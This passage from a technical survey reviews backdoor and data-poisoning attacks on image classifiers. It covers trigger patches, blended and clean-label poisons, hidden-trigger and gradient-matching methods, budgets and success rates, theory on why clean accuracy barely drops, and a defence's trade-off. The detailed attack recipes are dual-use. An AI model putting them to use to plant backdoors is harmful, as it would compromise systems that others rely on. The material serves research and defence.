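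Results also depend on what else the attacker controls. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attackers who supply a dataset, attackers who run the training for the victim, and attackers who supply a finished model. Gu and colleagues studied the last two. In their main scenario, a client pays someone else to train a network and checks its accuracy before accepting it. The dishonest trainer poisons the data and can also change the training settings. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or batch size to make the network fit the poisoned data. An attacker who only supplies data can't make those changes.

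### When the attacker runs the training

The digit experiments used MNIST and a small network that classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly after training on clean data. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image. Gu and colleagues tested the single pixel on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell, while at most 0.09% of the digits stamped with the trigger did not receive the attacker's label. A more demanding attack made the network label each stamped digit as the next digit up, so it still had to recognise a 3 in order to call it a 4.

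They also attacked a system that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note, placed on the sign.

| Attack and trigger | Clean accuracy, honest network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: answer with the next digit | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.44% |
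| Stop sign to speed limit: yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Stop sign to speed limit: picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Stop sign to speed limit: picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Any sign to a random wrong label: yellow square | 90.0% | 86.4% | 98.7% |

In the last row, any wrong label counts as a success, and the honest network already misclassified 18% of the stamped signs. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset, on a real stop sign near the researchers' office. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it and photographed it, the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

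Some of the damage shows up only in per-class accuracy. With the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a client who checked each class separately might have rejected that network. With the flower, accuracy on the same class fell by only 3.6 points.

Gu and colleagues then looked inside the networks and found that some filters in the digit network's first convolutional layer, which scan the image for small local patterns, had specialised in detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the sign network, perhaps because signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles. But three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. The other neurons behaved much the same with or without it.

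These neurons can survive partial retraining. In another experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American network, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains the rest on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network built the same way from one without a backdoor. With the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the backdoor-free version. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before the user downloaded the network strengthened the attack, lowering accuracy to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% without it. An attacker who can only poison the training data couldn't do this, because it requires editing the weights directly.

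### When the attacker supplies only data

The basic attack works even when the attacker does not control the training. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated it on CIFAR-10 with a standard network and training settings. About 75 stamped and relabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to plant a very effective backdoor.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave their attacker even less, with no knowledge of the victim's network or of its other training data. The victim trains a face-recognition network from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, and the attacker wants the network to mistake other people for one of them. To make the trigger hard to see, the attacker blends a pattern k into the whole picture:

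$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

A small α makes the pattern hard to see in the training data. If nobody inspects the images at test time, the attacker can use a larger α there, which makes the attack more reliable. Using random noise as the pattern, 115 poisoned training images gave a success rate of 97.43% with α = 0.2 in training and α = 0.5 at test time. The network's accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poisoned images.

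The 115 poisoned pictures make up only about 0.02% of the whole dataset, but they are all labeled with the same person's name. The average person in the dataset has roughly 470 pictures, so about a fifth of the pictures under that name would be poisoned.

Someone standing in front of a camera can't blend noise into the whole photograph, so Chen and colleagues also tried glasses as a trigger. Pasting purple sunglasses on 57 faces gave a success rate of about 90%, with clean accuracy between 97.5% and 98.0%. They then photographed five volunteers from five angles wearing real sunglasses or reading glasses, and tested each attack on a person whose photographs were not among the poisons. With 40 poisons, half of them real photographs and half edited, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two volunteers. For the other three, the attack still failed on some photographs with 200 poisons.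 The reading glasses were less reliable than the sunglasses.

In 2026 tests, the old attacks still worked, but how well they worked depended heavily on the share of training data that was poisoned. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three different shares of poisoned data, using several earlier attacks as baselines. In the table, "blended" is the attack by Chen and colleagues, SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

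| Attack | λ = 0.5% | λ = 1% | λ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3% / 100% | 92.0% / 100% | 92.1% / 100% |
| Blended | 90.6% / 92.0% | 90.9% / 97.4% | 91.1% / 100% |
| SSBA | 91.1% / 48.3% | 91.2% / 84.1% | 91.2% / 98.1% |
| BppAttack | 91.0% / 5.1% | 90.2% / 12.8% | 91.5% / 98.3% |

Clean accuracy stays within two points throughout the table, while attack success ranges from 5% to 100%. A visible patch needs very little poison, much less than the subtler triggers. The patch also works on a far larger network. Against a vision transformer on TinyImageNet, BadNets succeeded at least 99.8% of the time at all three poison levels, with clean accuracy of about 83%.

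Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, poisoned a higher share of the training data, 10%, and trained a clean network for comparison, which scored 91.19% on CIFAR-10. BadNets gave a clean accuracy of 90.46% and an attack success rate of 99.93%, and the blended attack gave 90.30% and 98.63%. Across ten attacks, clean accuracy averaged 89.78%, 1.4 points below the clean network.

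### Keeping the labels correct

Most of these attacks put visibly wrong labels in the training set, where a careful defender might find them. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, so a person checking those 300 by hand would soon notice the wrong labels.

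The obvious remedy, stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged, hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class (1,250 images), the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten possible target classes.

The training loss shows why. If the network gives the label y_a probability p_a, the loss is −log p_a, and its derivative with respect to the score z_a for that label is

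$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a}=p_a-1$$

Training therefore raises the label's score in proportion to 1 − p_a, where p_a is the probability the network already gives that label. The features present in the image, including the trigger, share the increase. When the network already recognises a stamped bird as a bird with 99% probability, the factor is only 0.01. Such a correctly labelled image adds almost nothing to the association between the trigger and the label, because its other features already explain the label. For a stamped dog labelled "bird", which the network gives a 1% probability of being a bird, the factor is 0.99.

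Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise before stamping them. In the more effective of their two methods, the attacker takes a separately trained network f′ and looks for a small change that raises its loss as much as possible:

$$x_{\text{hard}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le 300}\;\ell\big(f'(x'),y\big)$$

Each image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 255, so a change with an ℓ2 norm of 300 is about 5.4 per value if spread evenly. A person still sees a bird, but the bird is harder for the victim's network to recognise, so the network learns to rely on the trigger. With 75 such images (λ = 0.15%), the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes. Test accuracy stayed at about 87%, or 92% when the victim used random shifts and flips.

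The researchers checked this explanation by tracking the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger present, the loss was as low as on clean images, or lower, but it stayed high when they removed the trigger. The network had therefore fitted these images without learning to recognise what they showed.

Random shifts and flips at first defeated the attack because they can move a corner trigger or cut it off. Copying the trigger into all four corners solved this and made the attack stronger than it had been without shifts and flips. A much fainter trigger also worked with 300 poisoned examples. Using the full-strength trigger at test time then raised success to nearly 100% wherever the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time.

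According to the review of earlier work in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors, which keep the correct labels on poisoned examples, generally need more poisoned data than dirty-label ones and succeed less often.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

Even with correct labels, someone who looks through the training data might notice that many birds have the same marks in their corners. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the marks by adapting feature collision. Their attacker takes an image t from the target class and an image s from the source class, stamps the trigger on s only, and looks for a poison z that resembles t in its pixels and the stamped s in its features:

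$$z=\arg\min_{z'}\;\big\|\phi(z')-\phi(T(s))\big\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|z'-t\|_\infty\le 16$$

Under this constraint, no pixel value may change by more than 16. A single pair would produce a backdoor that works only for one image with the trigger in one place, so the algorithm optimises many poisons together. At every step, it draws new source images, stamps the trigger on them at random positions, and matches each poison to a stamped image with similar features. The victim doesn't see the trigger until the attacker uses it.

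In the main experiment, the victim took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer to separate two classes, using 800 images of each. The attacker added 100 poisons (ε = 6.25%). Clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.2%, while accuracy on source images with the trigger fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, so the attack worked on about 56% of them. Poisons with visible triggers and wrong labels did only slightly better, at about 58%. With 20 classes, the hidden trigger worked 69% of the time when the source images came from one chosen class, but only 31% of the time when they could come from any class.

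Like feature collision, this attack needs a known and fixed feature extractor. When Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Sleeper Agent* on networks trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its success rate averaged 4%. The clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues also averaged about 4%, but Souri and colleagues had dimmed its trigger to keep every pixel change within 16 out of 255, so this result is little evidence of how well the attack works with a visible trigger.

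Souri and colleagues used gradient matching instead, with the adversarial loss averaged over stamped images from the source class:

$$A(\theta)=\operatorname*{avg}_{x\in\text{source}}\;\ell\big(f(T(x),\theta),\,y_a\big)$$

This alone gave a success rate of only 34%. Poisoning the training images with the largest gradients, which influence training most, raised it to 63%. Also retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while building the poisons, so that they suited a network already affected by them, raised it further to 85%. The next table shows how the success rate depends on the budget when the victim trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

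| Poisons (λ) | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 92.34% | 92.33% | 24.7% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 92.36% | 92.34% | 49.8% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 92.31% | 92.25% | 72.5% |
| 500 (1%) | 92.31% | 92.16% | 85.3% |

These rates are for one source class and one target class, so they aren't directly comparable with those for BadNets, which causes images of every class to be classified as the target. They also depend on the attacker knowing the design of the victim's network. Poisons built on a single ResNet-18 worked only about 30% of the time on other designs, while poisons built on several designs, none of them the victim's, averaged 54%. Limiting pixel changes to 8 instead of 16 cut the success rate from 85% to 37%.

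### Very small budgets with correct labels

*Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that needs even less poison. The attacker knows only some representative examples of the target class and alters 0.5% of that class, or 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. The method optimises the trigger instead of the images that carry it. It searches for a faint pattern that already pushes a surrogate network towards predicting the target class, which encourages the classifier to learn the pattern even though the labels are correct. The backdoor works on images from any class, and accuracy on clean images barely changes.

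In their 2026 comparison, Zhu and colleagues measured a success rate of 95.53% for this attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images was 90.73%, less than half a percentage point below that of their network trained on clean data. They report a poison share of 10%, but 10% of the whole training set would be every image in the target class, so for clean-label attacks the figure may refer to 10% of that class.

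### Simpler classifiers

Backdoor attacks do not require a deep network. Khan and Abusaqer used the same white corner square to backdoor three older kinds of classifier, including a linear support vector machine (SVM). The table compares their backdoor results with the results for random wrong labels, both with 20% of the training images altered (ε = 25%).

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, random wrong labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
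|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

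Backdoor success ranged from 96.67% to 100% across all three poison levels. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 points on MNIST and 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, and the linear SVM lost the most on both. More wrong labels didn't always reduce accuracy further. The SVM lost 6.6 points on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of the labels wrong and 6.0 points with 20% wrong, but this difference is probably due to chance.

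Logistic regression on these images has only 7,850 parameters, so a backdoor doesn't need many layers or millions of spare weights to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. The linear models were sensitive to random wrong labels, but their clean accuracy fell only a little when the same number of mislabelled images carried a trigger.

### When clean accuracy does fall

Clean accuracy falls most when the attacker stamps every training image of the target class. Turner and colleagues found that the network then relied entirely on the trigger to recognise that class and misclassified every clean test image of it. On CIFAR-10, this would lower overall accuracy by about 9 points. The shared noise that made a network fail on birds works in much the same way.

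Large budgets can reduce clean accuracy well before that point. In the digit experiments by Gu and colleagues, the error rate on clean images rose with the share of stamped images. Saha and colleagues increased the number of hidden-trigger poisons from 50 to 400, alongside 1,600 clean images, which raised ε from about 3% to 25%. Clean accuracy fell from 98.8% to 96.1%, while attack success rose from about 40% to 79%.

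A trigger can also be so faint that it lowers clean accuracy. When Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon cat into faces at α = 0.02, no pixel value changed by more than about 5 out of 255. With 1,154 of these poisoned images, about 0.2% of the dataset, clean accuracy fell from 97.83% to 95.59%. At α = 0.05, the same number left it at 97.22%. This is probably because the faintest poisons are nearly ordinary faces with the wrong name, so the network can't fit them without also changing its answers for similar clean faces. Some of the fall may reflect lower confidence rather than wrong answers, because the researchers counted a prediction as correct only if its probability exceeded 85%.

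Triggers that resemble something in the clean data should cause similar trouble. This may be why the white square lowered the SVM's accuracy more on clothes than on digits. The corner is always dark in the digit images, but a shoe or a bag might reach into it. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and clothes are also harder to classify in general.

The largest drop in clean accuracy at a small budget is in the ImageNet tests by Souri and colleagues. They poisoned 0.05% of the training images. Clean accuracy was then 67.84% for ResNet-18, compared with 69.76% for a clean network, and 68.60% for MobileNetV2, compared with 71.88%. The attack succeeded on 44% of the stamped source images for ResNet-18 and 41% for MobileNetV2. But the accuracies given for the clean networks equal the published accuracies of two widely used pretrained networks, so differences in training may explain some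 of the gap.

### Why a good test score cannot rule out a backdoor

An ordinary test set contains no triggered images, and neither raising the required accuracy nor collecting more clean test images changes that.

The victim could look for a backdoor by adding possible triggers to images, but there are far too many to check. Even if the victim knew that the trigger was a square of 3 by 3 pixels, each black or white, there would be 512 patterns and 900 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, or 460,800 combinations. Allowing other colours, sizes and shapes makes the number vastly larger. Testing a trigger similar to the real one may not reveal the backdoor either. When Chen and colleagues tested their backdoored networks with the wrong pair of glasses, the attack success rate was 0%.

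Small drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret. The victim usually has no network trained on clean data for comparison, and accuracy varies slightly between training runs even without poisoning. In the face-recognition experiments that used a single photograph as the trigger, the poisoned networks scored between 97.50% and 97.85%, while the clean network scored 97.83%.

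## Why a backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean inputs

In Khan and Abusaqer's tests, mislabelled digits reduced logistic regression's accuracy much less when each digit had a white square in the corner.

Most of the difference comes from the corner pixels, which are dark in every clean digit and so have a value of zero. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights on those pixels don't affect its answer on a clean digit. Training can fit the wrong labels by changing the corner weights and leaving the others almost unchanged.

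The same argument works for any direction in the space of inputs that clean data don't use. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove it for linear classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier gives an input x the score w·x and answers +1 if the score is positive. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{(x,y)}\max\big(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x\big)$$

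where the first term keeps the weights small and C sets how much errors count. Suppose clean inputs have no component along a unit vector u, and the attacker adds one poison, ru, with the label +1. Write the weights as w = w₀ + au, with w₀ perpendicular to u. The objective then splits into two parts that have no variable in common:

$$\Big[\tfrac12\|w_0\|^2+C\sum_{\text{clean}}\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w_0\cdot x\big)\Big]+\Big[\tfrac12a^2+C\max\big(0,\,1-ar\big)\Big]$$

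The first bracket is the training problem without the poison, so w₀ is the same as it would be on clean data. Only w₀ affects the score of a clean input, so the poisoned and clean classifiers agree on every clean input. The second bracket is smallest at a = Cr when the poison's length r is at most 1/√C, and at a = 1/r when the poison is longer. Once r reaches 1/√C, the classifier gives the poison a score of 1. If clean scores lie between −B and B, the attacker can then add B times the poison to any clean input, which raises its score by B and makes the classifier predict +1.

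To check this, Peinemann and colleagues added a column of zeros to several datasets and used it for the attack. On 100 random test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions agreed to two decimal places in every case.

### Room for a second task

An unused direction is one example of what Manoj and Blum called excess memorisation capacity in 2021. According to Peinemann and colleagues' summary of their work, a model has this capacity if it can learn more than its intended task, and a backdoor is impossible without it. The result covers classifiers with two classes of roughly equal size.

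Their linear example has inputs with d coordinates that in fact fill only a smaller subspace. The remaining directions leave room for a backdoor. To reach an error rate of at most ε_adv on triggered inputs, with a probability of failure of at most δ, the proof needs a number of poisons on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\Big(d+1+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in this expression, so the poisons can be an arbitrarily small share of a large enough dataset. But their number can still be very large, about 80,000 for handwritten digits with 784 pixels and an error rate of 1%, ignoring a constant factor. Real attacks on digits need far fewer, so the expression gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough but is a poor estimate of how many an attack needs.

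Photographs have less obvious room for a trigger than images of digits do, because every pixel varies across clean photographs and any trigger has to use pixels that also hold ordinary content.

### When clean data vary along the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a model with two classes of equal size, each a Gaussian cloud of points. Clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's direction, v. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, the source class, moves those points by α in the direction v, and relabels them as the other class.

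| Cluster | Share of the training data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source class | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean target class | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned source points | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

Since π counts only the source class, the poisons' share of the whole set is λ = π/2.

The classifier is a single "quadratic neuron",

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c$$

which answers with the sign of f. The squared term is a simple feature detector that responds to inputs lying far out along u in either direction. Seddik and Seddik fit w, β and c by least squares, assuming unlimited training data, and then solve for the accuracy exactly. Let S be the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations of the noise, and Φ the standard normal distribution function. Then

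$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi(S)+O(\pi^2)$$

Φ(S) is the accuracy without poison. When the poison fraction π is small, the loss in accuracy is roughly proportional to π², so halving π cuts the loss to about a quarter.

The missing term appears in each class separately but cancels in the average. Relabelling makes −1 slightly more common in the training data, which slightly lowers the scores near the boundary. Some clean source points then fall below zero and are misclassified, while about as many clean target points that used to score above zero now fall below it and are classified correctly.

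For example, with S = 1.5, a classifier without the squared term, and a trigger two standard deviations long, clean accuracy is 93.3% in both classes before poisoning. Poisoning 1% of the source class lowers that class's accuracy to 93.0% and raises the target class's to 93.6%. The average falls by less than 0.02 percentage points. Poisoning 2% lowers it by about 0.07 points, four times as much.

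A defender who scored each class separately could see the larger shift, but it would be hard to spot because the standard error at this accuracy is 0.8 points with 1,000 test inputs per class. If the two classes differ in size, the gain in one may not offset the loss in the other.

### How strong the trigger must be

Clean accuracy is similar with and without the squared term, but the attack needs a much stronger trigger without it.

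Without the squared term, the poisons can only tilt the weights. The tilt along the trigger is proportional to πα, because π sets how many poisoned points there are and α sets how far out they are. At test time the trigger moves an input by α along the same direction, so the input's score changes by an amount proportional to πα². To keep that change constant with fewer poisons, α has to grow like π^(−1/2).

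The squared term's coefficient β grows like πα², where π is the fraction of poisoned training examples and α is the trigger's size. At test time β multiplies α², so the push is proportional to πα⁴. To keep the push constant as π falls, α only has to grow like π^(−1/4). An attacker with one hundredth as many poisons needs a trigger about 3.2 times stronger with the squared term, compared with 10 times stronger without it.

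Let A be the trigger's size in standard deviations of the clean data along its own direction. For a trigger at right angles to the line between the classes (after rescaling for the data's spread) and very small π, the attack success rate is

$$\Phi\Big(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,E\Big),\qquad E_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{\pi A^2}{\pi A^2+2},\qquad E_{\text{learned}}=\frac{\pi A^4}{\pi A^4+4}$$

The table uses this formula to find the trigger needed for 90% success when S = 1.5.

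| Source class poisoned (π) | Share of the whole set (λ) | Trigger needed, fixed features | Trigger needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 25 standard deviations | 6.0 standard deviations |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 251 standard deviations | 18.8 standard deviations |

Both versions have the same maximum success rate because E can't exceed 1. That maximum is 98.5% for S = 1.5 and at least 97.7% for every S.

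"Fixed" and "learned" refer to the direction u. If u is random and training can't change it, it hardly overlaps with the trigger. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the typical overlap is 1.8% of the maximum. At π = 1%, the squared term dominates only when the overlap exceeds roughly 32%. Modern networks adapt their features, which Seddik and Seddik represent by pointing u at the trigger from the start. When they instead trained u with the rest of the model, with 10% of the source class poisoned, the overlap reached 95% of the maximum for a trigger of size 4 and 64% for one of size 16, because detecting the trigger helped fit the labels.

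This fits the view of Khaddaj and colleagues, whose 2023 paper Seddik and Seddik cite, that a backdoor is a strong feature that the network learns like any other. Measurements inside a deep network also fit this view. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a trigger on about 1% of the images and compared the average feature vectors of the classes. For clean images, the averages of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced the distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. The network had kept the clean classes apart while moving triggered images from all of them close to the target class.

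The experiments provide only limited evidence for the two strength laws. The measured slopes were close to −1/2 and −1/4 on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 ships and birds. However, the image data were random points drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as the real images, so the test confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about real images. In a separate comparison on MNIST, at π = 1% and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. Clean accuracy was also different, at 97% and 85%, though under the theory it should be equal. The two models must therefore differ in some way the theory doesn't cover, and that difference may explain part of the gap in attack success.

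A more direct test compared two training runs of an ordinary neural network, one with its features nearly frozen and one with them free to change. When the features were free to change, a weaker trigger was enough at every poison level, on synthetic data and on all three image datasets. This supports the direction of the effect but doesn't confirm the exact exponents.

### A stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

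In Seddik and Seddik's model, the trigger has the same strength in training and at test time. A real attacker may be more constrained at test time, for example to a sticker small enough to go unnoticed on a road sign. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fix the test trigger and vary only the strength of the training trigger. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success first rises and then falls.

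The single-poison example already shows this pattern. Its weight along the trigger was a = Cr for a short poison of length r and a = 1/r for a long one. If C = 1 and the test trigger has length 2, the trigger raises an input's score by 2a. A poison of length 0.5 raises the score by 1, and a poison of length 1 raises it by 2. A poison of length 4 raises it by only 0.5, because a tiny weight is enough to give a very long poison its label, and training doesn't increase the weight beyond that.

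Flynn and colleagues prove the same pattern for linear classifiers trained on two Gaussian clouds, with about as many dimensions as training examples. For squared loss, the weight along the trigger is approximately

$$h_v(\alpha)=\frac{k_1\alpha}{k_2+k_3\alpha^2}$$

with positive constants k₁, k₂ and k₃. It peaks at α = √(k₂/k₃) and then falls towards zero. For logistic regression it eventually falls at least as fast as (log α)/α.

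Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger, α. At α = 0 there is no trigger, and a poisoned image is an ordinary image with the wrong label. To fit it, the classifier has to weaken its response to the real difference between the classes. With a strong trigger, the classifier can fit the poisoned images separately, without weakening that response. In the face-recognition results of Chen and colleagues, the faintest trigger also reduced clean accuracy the most.

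When a linear classifier is fitted to limited data, its weights contain random noise as well as a response to the real difference between the classes. Weakening that response makes the noise relatively larger, so accuracy falls. If the weights contained only the response, weakening it would do no harm, because halving every weight changes no answers. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars, Flynn and colleagues estimate that the noise makes up about 20% of the variance in the classifier's scores. The trigger contributes less than 0.5%.

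They also found that a trigger is most effective in the direction in which clean data vary least. Few clean examples contradict a large weight in that direction, so training can make the weight large with little increase in loss. Seddik and Seddik's formulas give the same result, because a trigger of a given length spans more standard deviations where the standard deviation is small. In their commentary, they state the reverse, that high-variance directions are easier for the attacker to exploit, but this doesn't follow from their definition of A.

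Several of these assumptions are doubtful for images. Classes of photographs aren't Gaussian, deep networks aren't linear, and a trigger may overlap with what distinguishes the classes. Assuming no overlap worked well for a small patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, where the patch's interaction with the class difference contributed only 0.05% of the variance in scores. The same assumption would be riskier for a trigger in the middle of an object. The Gaussian assumption also worked reasonably well for logistic regression, whose results on the real images closely followed the predictions.

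The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Flynn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes from cars, using about 9,600 images with 5% poisoned, and repeated the experiment 25 times. The trigger brightened a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. Its strength at test time was 0.5, or about 37 out of 255 for each colour value, and its strength in training ranged from 0 to three times that. As the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked and then fell. Triggers along low-variance directions worked best. All three patterns hold in this one deep network, with two classes and one kind of patch. The theory doesn't explain why, because it doesn't model features that change during training.

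### When one poison is enough

Peinemann and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a direction at random, either because no unused direction exists or because the attacker doesn't know one. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given input, so with high probability the cosine of its angle to each of the n clean inputs is below some small number τ. The attacker has to know n, the learning method, the constant C, the largest length R of a clean input and the range of the model's scores, but none of the training examples.

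The proof for linear classifiers is short. After training, w equals C times the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is exactly 1 for any example whose score for its own label is still below 1. If the poison x_p, of length r, were such an example, its score would be at least

$$w\cdot x_p\;\ge\;C r^2-C\,n\tau R\,r$$

because each clean example can pull against it by at most CτRr. If the right-hand side is greater than 1, the poison's score can't be below 1 after all. Solving for r gives the required length:

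$$r>\tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\Big)$$

With τ = 0 this becomes 1/√C, the length needed in an unused direction. Otherwise it is roughly nτR. For 50,000 inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, τ has to be about 0.09 for a 95% chance that every angle is close enough to 90 degrees. The poison would then have to be about 4,400 times as long as the longest clean image, which is impossible in an image file because pixel values have a maximum.

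In practice much shorter poisons work, because clean examples don't all oppose the poison as strongly as they could. Peinemann and colleagues attacked linear models and fully connected networks with one poison each, and the classifiers then gave the attacker's label to every test input carrying the patch. Clean accuracy fell modestly in some cases and otherwise hardly changed. In the CIFAR-10 test, a network with five hidden layers learned to separate vehicles from animals, and the poison was no longer than the longest clean image. The patch was about four times that length, which makes any patched input at least three times as long as a normal one, so a simple check on input size would catch it. Peinemann and colleagues don't study whether their attack can evade such checks.

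Their proof for networks relies on the patch being so large. The networks have ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, and no constant terms. Multiplying an input by a positive number therefore multiplies the output by the same number, so

$$f(x+\alpha x_p)=\alpha\,f\big(x_p+x/\alpha\big)$$

As α grows, the original picture x becomes a small disturbance of the poison, whose label the network has learned. This argument doesn't carry over directly to most image networks, because they have constant terms and their inputs have limited pixel values. The proof also assumes very wide layers whose weights move only a limited distance during training.

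In the general case, Peinemann and colleagues show that the error on clean data is at most the error on the poisoned distribution times 1/(1 − 1/n), where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, the factor is 1.00002. The bound guarantees low error on clean data only if the model has learned the poisoned distribution well, because it doesn't limit how much the poison raises the error on that distribution.

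### The price of removing the room

If backdoors live in a model's spare capacity, a defender could try to take that capacity away. Granziol analyses one way to do so, using kernel regression, a method that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples and behaves like a very wide network. Suppose m nearly identical poisons lie close to a triggered test input, and no other examples matter there. The poisons then change the prediction by approximately

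$$\frac{m}{c+m}$$

times their similarity to the test input. Here c is the number of training examples multiplied by the strength of the ordinary penalty on large weights. The effect grows in proportion to m at first and reaches half its maximum at m = c. A stronger penalty raises c and weakens the poisons, but it also makes it harder to fit the clean labels.

Granziol's defence adds a more specific penalty. A backdoored network's loss changes steeply when a few pixels turn into the trigger, so the defence penalises steep changes of that kind:

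$$\text{average loss}+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\operatorname*{avg}_{x}\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

The larger κ is, the flatter the loss has to be around each input. Granziol proves that raising κ always reduces the model's capacity to fit data and increases its error on the training set. Granziol concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without giving up expressive power, but the proof covers only this penalty. For example, a defence that finds and removes the poisons needn't restrict the model.

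The next table shows results for a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR images with random crops and flips. Each time the training software loaded an image from outside the target class, it added an L-shaped trigger with 2% probability. This attack requires control of the training process, so it assumes a stronger attacker than one who only supplies data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

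| Penalty κ | 90 passes through the data | 450 passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% / 82.10% | 84.19% / 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% / 71.96% | 82.28% / 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% / 6.63% | 79.05% / 70.68% |

With 90 passes, making the penalty ten times stronger nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Longer training recovered 3.9 of those points but raised attack success from 7% to 71%, almost the same result as the medium penalty after 90 passes (79.18% accuracy and 71.96% attack success). At the weaker penalties, longer training helped a little, giving 82.28% accuracy instead of 80.85% for the same attack success of about 82%.

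## Attacks that try to lower overall accuracy

Targeted and backdoor attacks leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, partly because the attacker wants them to. An indiscriminate attacker tries to lower it, so these attacks directly test whether the accuracy of deep networks holds up. They have worked against linear models since 2012, sometimes causing large drops in accuracy. Against deep networks, a poisoning rate of 3% mostly lowered accuracy by a few percentage points until 2023, when a new method lowered it by more than 13 points on two standard networks.

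### Linear models

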